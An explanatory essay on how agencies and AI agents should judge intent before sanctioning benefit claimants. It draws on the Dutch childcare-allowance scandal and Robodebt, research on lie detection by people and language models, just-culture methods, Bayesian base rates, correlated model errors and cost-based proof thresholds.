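The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later refunded $20.8 million. Claimants who also wanted damages waited much longer. The state's Supreme Court let their seven-year-old lawsuit continue in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022, *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek*). In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

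### Full repayment for small faults

Since 2005 Dutch parents have been able to claim an allowance for childcare, but they must pay part of the cost themselves. The tax office pays the allowance in advance and checks the details later, in the early years sometimes up to five years later. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how a missing signature or an underpaid parental share was enough for the office to set the parent's allowance for the whole year at zero.

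Suppose a parent received €10,000 and should have added €1,000 of her own, but paid only €800. A proportionate correction would be about €200, the amount she failed to pay. Under the "all or nothing" approach, she had to repay the full €10,000, although the money had already gone to the childcare provider. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest repayment demands.

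The law did not clearly require the tax office to cancel the allowance. In 2009 the government's legal adviser told the office that it could lower the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits. He considered the strict reading of the law no more than "arguable". The office chose that reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the choice until October 2019.

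Parents in debt could ask for a repayment plan that took account of their income. The tax office refused if it thought the debt was probably due to "malice or gross negligence" (also translated as "intent or gross negligence"). A parent given this label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each on a debt of €10,000. If she fell behind, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

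Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. When the government later checked a random sample, it judged 94% of the labels unjustified by present-day criteria. That figure includes cases where officials had not recorded a proper reason or had not told the parent what it was, so it doesn't show that 94% of these parents were innocent. Without a recorded reason, nobody can tell which of them had done anything seriously wrong.

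An internal memo from February 2016 suggests that the label could have little to do with intent. It proposed automatically labelling any parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone acted on the memo. Under the proposal, the parent who was €200 short would have counted as malicious or grossly negligent because she owed €10,000, even though she owed that much only because of the all-or-nothing approach.

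Often the parents had not caused the problem. Some childcare businesses advertised "free childcare", and their customers did not know that the rules forbade it. From 2013 a special team looked for fraudulent businesses, and the tax office stopped the allowances of all parents who used a suspected one, sometimes without warning and before looking at any individual family. Senior officials discussed this approach as being right about 80% of parents and wrong about 20%, but they had no data for either number. In the CAF 11 case, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the tax office still pursued the parents.

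The National Ombudsman reported on the CAF 11 families in August 2017, but ministers and senior officials treated the case as isolated. Questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led the ministry to re-examine it in 2019. The Council of State reversed its position that October, and the government introduced proportionate repayment in December. The whole government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after promising affected families at least €30,000 each, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

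The compensation programme then made the opposite error and paid people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which relies on reporting by the newspaper NRC, puts their number at 20,000 or more. An agency trying to make amends still needs to check what happened in each case.

### What a better model would not fix

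A capable language model might have prevented some of these errors. It could have read the warehouse worker's last payslip and identified when his job ended. A whistle-blower in Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, described other mistakes that a model could plausibly catch. The system sometimes counted the same income twice because it failed to identify the employer correctly, and it included income that should not have counted.

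But the whistle-blower also said that the department did not let staff check the results against evidence the person or the employer had already provided. A model under that rule would have to ignore the same payslips, however well it could read them.

The Dutch rule is a clearer case, since a model that reliably spotted missing signatures would have led to more cancelled allowances. The tax office already had a machine-learning model that picked out suspicious applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found the model's use discriminatory because one indicator drew on the applicant's nationality. Removing that indicator would have made the selection fairer, but the parents selected would still have faced full repayment for a small fault. The law had no hardship clause allowing officials to make exceptions. Government advisers had recommended one in 2004, but the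 cabinet rejected it because exceptions would slow down a system that had to pay so many people.

Financial targets made matters worse. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. In Australia, managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and left staff concerns out of their reports to the minister. An operator that measures how much an AI agent saves could wait to count a debt until someone has confirmed the period and the cause, and subtract any debt it later has to cancel.

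Inquiries like these are good evidence of how a failure happened, because investigators could read internal memos and question officials under oath. But nobody can estimate a typical error rate from three scandals, because parliaments do not hold inquiries into data-matching programmes that work. To estimate one, auditors would need to check random samples of decisions from many systems, including ones that have attracted no complaints.

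### Five checks before asking about intent

In the laundry worker's case, an AI agent or a caseworker could make the following checks before considering whether she lied. If any check fails, the agency should correct its own record or keep investigating, and should not demand money in the meantime.

1. **Source of the data.** Find out who recorded the $1,420, when, and for what purpose. Ask the employer to confirm it, and ask for the payslip behind it. A second government database that copied the figure from the first does not confirm anything.

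2. **Period matched.** Check that both figures cover the same days and measure the same kind of pay. If the employer's March total includes a shift from late February, find out whether the rule counts income when she earns it or when she receives it. If the record contains only a total for several months, get the individual payslips, and do not divide the total to fill the gap.

3. **Agency error.** Search the agency's own file before writing to her. She may have sent the correct payslip in March, and a member of staff may have typed the wrong number. Look for notes of telephone calls too, since a caseworker may have told her to leave out the overtime. If nobody kept notes, the agency can't rule this out, and it should not treat the gap in its records as evidence against her.

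4. **Identity.** Confirm that the payroll entry belongs to her and not to a colleague with a similar name or number. Check whether the employer appears under two names, such as the hotel and the company that owns it, because the system may then have counted one wage twice.

5. **Notice actually received.** Establish that the letter or message reached her, in a language she reads, and that it gave the two figures and enough time to find documents. A record that the agency sent it is not enough if the post came back or she has not opened her online account since. If she has not answered, try another way of reaching her before drawing any conclusion from her silence.

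## Gathering evidence of intent

Suppose the hotel confirms that it paid the laundry worker $1,420 in March, the dates match, nobody at the agency made a mistake, and the letter reached her. She replies, "I'm so sorry, I put down what went into my bank account." If the agency is considering a sanction, it must work out whether she believed in March that the $1,150 she reported was correct. An AI agent could judge this by how her reply sounds or by what she did.

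### How well people and models detect lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from true statements. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually have been right half the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard the speaker.

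Some honest people are more likely than others to look like liars. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers seem more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as anyone whose food assistance is at stake will be. Hartwig and Bond (2011) found in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying (a correlation of 0.59). A claimant who gets confused by the questions, perhaps because of a disability, may therefore seem dishonest.

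Language models have done no better at judging from words alone. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The models were right 54.6% of the time. The researchers also told them to follow one of seven theories about lying. Accuracy varied only from 51% to 59% across the theories, but the models judged 32% of the statements true under a theory that honest people offer checkable details, and 88% under a theory that people are honest by default. An operator who rewrites an agent's instructions could therefore make it more suspicious without making it better at detecting lies.

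Programs built specifically to detect lies do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 of them, for tests in which half the statements were lies. Large language models did slightly worse than much simpler statistical models, and accuracy fell by up to 4.7 percentage points on data from a different source. If a program with 74% accuracy erred equally often on true and false statements, it would call about a quarter of honest claimants liars. The average is uncertain, because only 36 of the 289 reports in the review used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

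An enforcer needs to distinguish lying from being wrong, and this is especially hard for models. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to write arguments for various statements and classed an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Models that had done well on other deception datasets performed near chance on this one. The language models labelled most of the arguments honest and tended to treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty. That tendency would count against the laundry worker, because her figure was wrong whether or not she lied.

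In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons language models gave for their verdicts. The models treated specific detail as a sign of truth, and vagueness, hesitation and self-justification as signs of lying. But a claimant who has to explain in August what she wrote in March may well be vague, and anyone who answers an accusation has to justify herself. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that people using a second language also tend to give simpler, less detailed accounts, which can resemble lies.

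Miah and colleagues got the best result in this group of studies, nearly 80%, on transcripts of court trials. The true and false labels in that collection were based partly on the verdicts, so a model could have scored well by guessing who lost the case. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any in these tests and may do better. But an honest claimant and a dishonest one could both write "I put down what went into my bank account", and no model could tell from that sentence alone which of them was honest.

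An agent should therefore give no weight to tone, fluency or an apology. A claimant may apologise because she is embarrassed by an honest mistake or because she is lying and thinks it will help. Her factual claims are more useful because the agent can check them, for example by finding out whether $1,150 reached her account. Markowitz and Levine note that evidence and confessions are the two best ways to detect a lie, and their experiment excluded both. An investigator with the right records may do much better than 54%.

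### What she knew, hid and gained

The most direct evidence of intent is evidence that the claimant knew the rule, because benefit fraud usually depends on knowledge. *Fraud Investigations*, a guide for claimants from the charity Turn2us, says that benefit fraud in Britain includes giving information you know is false and not reporting a change you know affects your benefit. If the laundry worker correctly entered her pay before tax in January and February, but switched to take-home pay in March, when she worked overtime, she probably knew which figure to enter.

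A ticked box under "I have read and understood the rules" is much weaker evidence, since many people tick such boxes without reading the rules, and someone else may have filled in the form. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) tells staff who suspect fraud to consider whether a person's agent made the false statement without that person's knowledge, whether the rules were clearly available, and whether the person seemed mentally and physically capable.

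Concealment is strong evidence of intent because someone who thinks her answer is right has little reason to hide the facts behind it. An altered payslip would be very hard to explain as a mistake. But leaving out a payslip that nobody asked for isn't concealment, and people hide things for reasons that have nothing to do with the agency. A claimant might use a second bank account to hide her wages from a violent partner, and an agent that found the account could easily miss that reason.

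Gain provides a motive, though honest mistakes can bring in money too. Suppose a woman under-reports her income on a monthly form that asks for pay before tax. If her errors were typing mistakes, some would probably have gone against her, but a misunderstanding could put every error in her favour, because take-home pay is always lower than pay before tax. It is better to ask what each explanation predicts. If she misread the form, her reports should match her take-home pay each month. If she reported a round $1,000 every month while her wages rose, misreading the form would not explain it.

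A person who reports her own violation before anyone asks has probably made an honest mistake, because someone who broke a rule for gain would not normally risk losing that gain by reporting it. American aviation has a rule based on this idea, which the psychologist James Reason describes in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). A pilot who reports a violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can avoid a fine or a licence suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years.

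Self-reporting can also mislead, because someone who expects an audit may confess first to look honest. Silence is even weaker evidence, because a claimant may not know her figure is wrong, or may have noticed the mistake and be afraid to report it. DWP's *Fraud and Error Deterrence/Prevention Message Testing* suggests that claimants who trust the department may manage their claims more openly. An agency that punishes people for coming forward will discourage others from doing so.

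### Whether other people would have made the same mistake

If many claimants enter take-home pay instead of gross pay, the form is probably confusing. An AI agent could check this more easily than a caseworker, because it can search thousands of files for reports that match take-home pay. But a violation may also be common because many people are cheating, for example if workers at a hotel tell each other that the agency never checks overtime. A rare mistake isn't suspicious in itself, because the claimant may have unusual circumstances, such as two employers with different pay periods.

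Airlines and hospitals deal with a similar problem through an approach called just culture, which aims to let staff report errors without fear while still punishing serious misconduct. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, a guide for health care, divides conduct into three kinds:

- Human error is unintentional, as when a nurse swaps two digits in a dose. Managers should console her and improve the system.
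- At-risk behaviour is a choice by someone who does not see the risk or wrongly thinks it is justified. A pharmacist who needs several containers of a drug might scan the first one repeatedly instead of scanning each. Managers should coach him and remove whatever encourages the shortcut.
- Reckless behaviour is recklessness as the Model Penal Code defines it, such as operating on a patient while drunk. Managers should consider discipline.

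ECRI warns that employers often treat every knowing breach of a rule as reckless, although many of the people responsible have only misjudged the risk. Benefit claimants can also knowingly break a rule because they misjudge the risk. If her payslips arrive after the reporting deadline, a claimant may knowingly enter an estimate, as her colleagues do, and assume that the agency will correct it later. She has deliberately broken the rule, but she hasn't tried to take money she isn't owed.

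According to the guide, at-risk behaviour can be recognised because it is often normal within the group and the person is often trying to help others. A reckless person usually acts out of self-interest and knows that colleagues behave differently. Self-interest is a poor sign of recklessness in benefit cases, because nearly everyone who claims a benefit does so for themselves or their family.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects in *A Just Culture in Your Organization* that sorting people by their assumed intentions "is only apparently simple". He is right that the three categories don't solve the problem of evidence, since a manager still has to find out what the nurse was thinking before choosing one.

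Reason recommends Neil Johnston's substitution test, which partly avoids this difficulty because it looks at what other people would have done. An investigator imagines someone with comparable qualifications and experience in the person's place, and asks whether the substitute would probably have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. If not, blaming the person serves no purpose. Reason adds that the investigator can ask the person's peers whether they could be sure of not doing the same.

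For the laundry worker, the substitute should be another part-time hotel worker who fills in the same form from the same payslip after a night shift. The substitute should also read about as well as she does and share her first language and any disability. A caseworker who handles the form every day is the wrong comparison. The agency could run the test by asking 20 such claimants to complete the form from a made-up payslip in the same format. If nine of them enter the take-home figure, most will have acted differently from her, but a mistake that nearly half make is poor evidence of dishonesty. If none of them does, her explanation is weaker, though she may still have made an unusual mistake.

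Failing the test does not show that she lied. Earlier in Reason's full procedure, the investigator asks whether the person knowingly broke a rule and whether the rule was clear and workable. The substitution test is mainly for people who did not knowingly break a rule, and failing it suggests possible negligence at worst. Even that finding may be unfair. For example, a technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would have failed the test, but he had largely taught himself the job, and Reason mainly blames his lack of training and supervision.

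James Reason suggests from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Assuming the same of benefit overpayments would be a mistake, because a claimant who under-reports her pay receives more money, whereas a pilot who makes an error puts himself in danger.

### What happens after a correction

A mistake that stops when someone points it out was probably honest, though stopping is only moderate evidence of this. A claimant who wants to follow the rules will change her reports once she understands them. A claimant who already knew the rule learns nothing new about it from a correction, but she does learn that the agency is watching, and she may stop for that reason.

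Repeating a violation before anyone has corrected it shows very little about intent. The young man in the Australian *Chaplin* case repeatedly reported his net pay, as someone who had misunderstood the question would. *Categorization of features considered by the detection models* (2025), an appendix to a survey of research on online abuse, suggests that users who repeatedly post abuse may be acting more intentionally. A Vietnam Airlines guide says that repeated errors are not presumed culpable and may call for more training. Both can be right, because much depends on whether anyone explained the problem between one violation and the next.

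Repetition after a correction is much stronger evidence, but only if the person read the correction, understood it and was able to act on it. If the agency posts a message to the claimant's online account in June and she first opens it in August, an error in her July report is no evidence of dishonesty. Or she may read the message promptly but not understand the instruction to report "gross earnings" because she doesn't know what "gross" means. A claimant with a brain injury might understand a telephone call but forget it by the end of the month. Some people without any disability are also far more absent-minded than others, as Reason points out.

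The agency can make this evidence more reliable by correcting people clearly. It could write, "In March you entered $1,150, the amount beside 'net pay' on your payslip. Please enter the amount beside 'gross pay', which was $1,420." It could then ask her to pick the right figure from a sample payslip and offer to phone her if she gets it wrong. If she chooses correctly and enters net pay again the next month, a misunderstanding becomes much less likely. The agency should also become more suspicious if she makes a different error in her own favour after each correction, although people can make a series of honest mistakes when the rules are complicated.

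### Intent in a short post

Online moderators often have much less evidence, sometimes only a single short post. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, compared platforms' policies with researchers' tools for detecting hate speech and cyberbullying. Several policies refer to intent. Twitter, now X, defined hateful groups partly as those that promote hateful conduct "systematically and intentionally". Instagram may allow users to share hate speech in order to challenge it, but asks them to make that purpose clear. TikTok's policy covered content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so a post could break it even without intent.

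The training data for detection tools seldom supports judgments about intent. Developers usually train these tools on posts that human annotators have labelled, for example as hateful or not hateful. Wang and colleagues examined 42 datasets of this kind. Twenty mentioned intent in the annotators' guidelines, 15 gave annotators context such as the surrounding conversation, 14 asked them to identify the target of the abuse, and only three did all of these.

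The researchers also reviewed 168 papers on detection models and looked for ten kinds of information beyond the text itself, such as earlier conversations, links between users and the platform's own rules. The most common kind was information about the user's account, which only 16 papers used. Only two used policies or rules, and no model used more than six of the ten kinds. Without context, a tool can easily misclassify a joke. One model, ToxicBERT, classified a complaint about unwashed dishes as threatening because the writer joked about killing the culprit.

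Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5, an early language model, several statements with and without context, and found that context affected how it interpreted them. This was a small demonstration. Their survey ended in early 2024, so newer moderation systems may use context better, but someone still has to supply it.

Under one proposal, annotators would see the conversation, the user's history and the platform's norms. Before labelling starts, dataset developers would answer a set of questions about their definitions and the context they provide, and share the answers with everyone involved. The extra context could make annotators disagree more, since people interpret it differently, but some disagreements arise because annotators have too little of it. Detection models would look up the platform's policy and relevant past exchanges, and explain their results. Moderators and users would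 report errors to the developers, with safeguards against organised false reports.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that platforms ask some users about their purpose before they post. Someone about to post a slur might choose between "I'm quoting this to criticise it" and "I'm describing abuse I received". The answer would give moderators evidence recorded before any dispute, and the question would give the user a moment to reconsider. The researchers cite earlier work in which prompts and warnings reduced offensive language and the sharing of misinformation. However, an abusive user could lie by choosing a harmless option.

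The same idea might work better on a benefit form. When the laundry worker enters $1,150, the form could ask, "Is this the amount before tax, or the amount you received?" If she chooses "the amount I received", the form can correct her mistake immediately. If she chooses "before tax", the agency has somewhat better evidence that she knowingly gave a false figure, though she may still not understand the difference.

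### The privacy cost of more context

Finding out what someone knew can require a lot of private information. West Dunbartonshire Council in Scotland compares its records with those of the Department for Work and Pensions, visits benefit claimants at home and obtains information from employers. It describes tips from the public as one of its most useful sources. A neighbour may know that a claimant has a job but will rarely know how she understood the form. Asking her colleagues would reveal that she receives benefits and that the agency suspects her. On a platform, a user's message history also includes messages from people who aren't suspected of anything.

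AI agents make the problem worse because they can quickly read ten years of messages that an agency's staff would once have had no time to read. Such a large search is also more likely to turn up something that looks suspicious by chance.

Context can also clear people, so an agency should be willing to look at it. After searching its own records, it can ask the claimant for her payslips and let her offer anything else that supports her account. It should question other people only if it is considering a sanction and their answers could change the decision. It should not treat a refusal to hand over private messages as concealment, since many honest people would refuse too.

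## Weighing the evidence and setting a threshold

Evidence of intent seldom settles a case by itself. Even if the laundry worker reported the right figure in January and February, she could have copied the wrong line of her payslip by mistake in March. An enforcer has to judge how likely a deliberate violation is, and whether that is likely enough to justify a sanction. Probability theory helps with both judgments if the enforcer has reasonable figures to put into it.

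### From a base rate to a probability of intent

A base rate is the share of cases in a group that are of a given kind, before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. In a hypothetical example, an agency has confirmed 10,000 violations, of which 500 (5%) are deliberate and 9,500 are honest mistakes. A signal, such as a switch to the wrong figure in a month with overtime, appears in 60% of the deliberate cases and 6% of the honest mistakes.

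The signal appears in 300 deliberate violators and 570 people who made honest mistakes. If the agency knows nothing else about a person who shows it, the probability that she acted deliberately is 300 out of 870, or about 34%. The probability is this low, even though the signal is ten times as common among deliberate violators, because people who made honest mistakes outnumber them nineteen to one overall.

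Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets it out in a form that is easy to use by hand:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Before considering the signal, the odds that a case is deliberate (the prior odds) are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears in deliberate cases divided by how often it appears in honest ones, which is 60% / 6% = 10. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 10 to 19, or a probability of 10/29, about 34%.

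The signal raises the probability that this claimant lied from 5% to 34%, which is a good reason to look further but not to punish anyone. An investigator might reason that only 6% of honest people show the signal, so the claimant is 94% likely to have lied. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the share of honest people who show the signal with the share of people showing the signal who are honest. The claimant's adviser could make the opposite mistake and call the signal worthless because most people who show it are honest.

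Now suppose the agency finds a second signal that is equally strong and independent of the first, meaning that among both honest people and deliberate violators, those who show one signal are as likely as the rest to show the other. Both signals then appear in 180 deliberate cases and about 34 honest ones, so the probability of intent when both appear is about 84%.

### When two signals have one cause

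The 84% is right only if the signals are independent. Suppose they are low figures on the monthly form and on the yearly renewal form, and both forms ask for "earnings" without explaining the word. Each signal still appears in 60% of deliberate cases and 6% of honest ones. But an honest person who misunderstands one form will usually misunderstand the other.

If 80% of the 570 honest people with a low monthly figure also have a low yearly one, both signals appear in 456 honest cases, instead of the 34 expected if the signals were independent. If 90% of the 300 deliberate violators show both, the probability of intent is 270 out of 726, or 37%. The yearly form adds about three percentage points, while an independent signal would have added about fifty.

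A British court made this mistake in the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. But genes or conditions in the home may make some families more prone to sudden infant deaths, so the two deaths were probably not independent. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

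Software can make the same error. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat every signal as independent, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. An agency could reasonably use such a program to decide which files to read first, but it should not treat a score of 99% as a 99% probability.

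Agreement between AI models can mislead in a similar way, for example if an operator asks several language models whether a claimant lied and treats a unanimous answer as near proof. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models made so many of the same mistakes that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

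Newer and more accurate models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies chose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Neither experiment tested judgments of intent, where shared mistakes could be more or less common. Still, an operator would probably learn more from one extra payslip than from a ninth model's opinion of the same file.

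### How sure an enforcer needs to be

An enforcer deciding on a sanction can err in two ways. It can punish someone who made an honest mistake, which causes harm C_FP (for "false positive"), or fail to punish a deliberate violator, which causes harm C_FN (for "false negative"). Let p be the probability that the violation was deliberate.

If the agency imposes the sanction, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. The sanction is the better choice only if it has the lower expected cost:

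(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan derives the rule for machine learning, and legal scholars have applied the same reasoning to trials since the 1960s. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed deliberate violation, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The claimant with two independent signals is below it, at 84%. If the agency sanctioned everyone who showed both signals, it would punish about 34 honest people and catch 180 deliberate violators. Counting each false accusation as 9 units of harm and each missed violator as 1, it would cause just over 300 units of harm to prevent 180. One more independent fact that is twice as common in deliberate cases as in honest ones would raise the claimant's probability to 91%, just above the threshold.

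The cost ratio is a moral judgment, and whoever runs the system should make it openly. Elkan warns that people who write down such costs often measure them from different starting points. A benefits agency could easily make this mistake by counting the whole overpayment in C_FN, the cost of missing a lie. The agency can recover the overpayment as a correction whether or not it punishes the claimant, so C_FN should include only what the sanction itself would achieve, mainly deterrence.

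The formula also assumes that the agency must decide now. At 84%, asking the employer for two more payslips may be better than punishing her or closing the case.

### Standards of proof

Courts express the same idea in words. Most civil cases require proof on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call a preponderance of the evidence. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the standard of "clear and convincing evidence" lies between the two. Courts do not normally attach numbers to these standards, but scholars have proposed some. The measures in the table's last column are suggestions.

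| Standard | Rough probability | Cost of a false accusation relative to a missed violation | Two-signal example (84%) | Measure it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Over 50% | Equal | Meets it | A formal warning |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75–80% | 3 to 4 times | Meets it | A modest fine or short suspension |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90–95% | 9 to 19 times | Falls short | A long ban or a criminal penalty |

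SNAP requires clear and convincing evidence for its bans. Expressed as a probability, that standard would let a state disqualify the claimant for a year on an 84% chance that the violation was deliberate. It also implies that a false accusation is only three or four times as bad as a missed violation, which seems too low a ratio when the penalty is a year without food assistance. The same standard could be easier to justify for a lighter penalty.

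Mild measures can have very low thresholds. Elkan points out that a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a wrong refusal costs $20 in annoyance and an approved fraud costs $980, the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud exceeds 2%. An agency can likewise ask a claimant to check a figure even when it thinks she is almost certainly honest, but freezing her payments needs a much higher threshold.

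In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the American legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that mathematical methods were less useful at trial than their supporters thought and conflicted with other values of the legal process. He feared that jurors with a formula would see their task as mechanical and lose sight of the person on trial. The danger is at least as great for an official who sees "91%" on a screen beside a threshold of 90%. An agent should therefore show its evidence and how uncertain its estimate is, and the official should be free to reject the estimate.

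At 84% the claimant probably did lie, so a probability below the threshold isn't a finding of innocence. Courts handle such cases with a burden of proof, a rule about who loses when a fact remains uncertain. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system must be able to recognise that an issue is "unproven" and apply that rule, instead of deciding on evidence that is too weak. For a sanction, the burden should fall on the agency, because it makes the accusation and has the power to investigate.

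### Why real base rates are hard to find

In the invented example, the agency knows that 5% of violations are deliberate. Real agencies mostly learn about intent only in the cases they investigate, which they choose because something looks suspicious. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, notes that medicine has long had the same problem, because doctors confirm a disease only in patients they decide to test.

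Suppose the agency investigates only the 870 people who show the first signal, finds 300 deliberate violators, and adopts 34% as its base rate. When the next claimant shows that signal, the agency multiplies the odds by ten again and arrives at 84%. This counts the same signal twice, and the correct probability is still 34%. The 200 deliberate violators who did not show the signal may remain in the agency's records as honest.

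*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in auditing. Suppose the true outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. If the scores match the outcomes, an auditor who checks every case scoring above 0.5 and hardly any below it will get an average close to 0.75. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how likely each case was to be audited. The correction is much harder if a caseworker chose cases for reasons she never wrote down, such as a tip from a neighbour. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of answers, unless the analyst makes further assumptions about how officials chose the cases.

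Published fraud figures are easy to misuse as base rates. In an answer that UK Parliament published in October 2026, a minister said that benefit fraud stood at 2.2%, without saying what this was a percentage of. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) shows that it is a share of benefit spending, which was £308.6 billion in 2025-26, so it is not the percentage of claimants who commit fraud. The rate also varies by benefit. Fraud accounts for 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, but there is almost no recorded fraud in the State Pension, which makes up almost half of all benefit spending.

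An agent judging a confirmed overpayment needs to know what share of overpaid claims involve deliberate violations. About 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims are overpaid, and fraud accounts for 81% of the money overpaid on that benefit. For Pension Credit, which tops up low incomes in old age, the fraud share is 34%. Both fraud figures are shares of money, not of claims. The department's supplementary tables also count the claims that contain at least one fraud, which is closer to what the agent needs.

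The answer also depends on which overpayments the agency counts. Fraud makes up 62% of the headline total for overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. That total excludes £1.03 billion paid to people whose condition had improved but whom the department would not reasonably expect to know they should report it. Including those overpayments lowers the fraud share to 24%.

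The DWP avoids the problem of selective labels because its staff reviewed a random sample of 13,043 claims. However, its fraud label includes unproven suspicions. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that if a claimant stops responding to the review or does not send the evidence, the department ends the claim and generally counts it as fraud. The claimant may have been hiding a job or may have been too ill to reply. The department recently began removing this assumed fraud when people returned to Universal Credit and supplied the missing evidence, and this change reduced its fraud estimate for 2024-25 by £130 million.

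An agency could get a better base rate by choosing confirmed violations at random and investigating each one fully, with "undetermined" as a permitted result. Until it has done that, it should see how much its conclusions depend on the base rate. With the signals from the invented example, they depend on it heavily:

| Share of violations that are deliberate | Probability of intent after one signal | After two independent signals |
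|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

Only the bottom row passes a 90% threshold. A model trained where 20% of violations were deliberate would also overestimate the probability of a deliberate violation where only 5% were, giving 71% for a claimant whose true probability was 34%. Elkan gives a formula for converting the 71% into the 34%. It works only if the signal is equally common among honest people in both places, and equally common among deliberate violators in both.

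### Blaming a person for what others did

A base rate describes other people, and many philosophers doubt that it could ever justify blaming someone. Their best-known example is the gatecrasher paradox, which Cohen published in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. Any spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, which is enough on the balance of probabilities, yet it would seem wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against him. A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. In a later version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, but few people would convict a prisoner picked at random, even though he is 99% likely to be guilty.

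The laundry worker could face the same reasoning. Suppose an audit finds that 95 of every 100 under-reports by staff at her hotel were deliberate. She under-reported too, so the probability that she did it deliberately would pass 90% before anyone had opened her file. Enoch and Spectre, in *Statistical resentment*, argue that such a statistic can never make it appropriate to resent a particular person, although a reliable friend's testimony can. If they are right, the statistic is also a poor basis for a sanction, because sanctioning someone is a way of blaming them.

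Some scholars think courts should rely on statistics more. Eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, argues that giving statistics less weight makes verdicts less accurate, which harms victims. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, considers lawsuits over harmful drugs and industrial negligence in which nobody could show which member of a group had caused the harm. He argues that refusing to hold anyone liable can be a serious injustice to the injured person. This argument is persuasive when the victim would otherwise get nothing, but weaker for a benefits agency, which can recover an overpayment without showing that anyone lied.

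Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, explain the suspicion of statistics differently. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. The hotel's 95% would be the same whether or not the laundry worker lied, but an altered payslip probably would not exist if she had been honest. Sensitivity also matters for deterrence, because the worker has less reason to stay honest if her colleagues' conduct is enough to get her punished for an honest slip.

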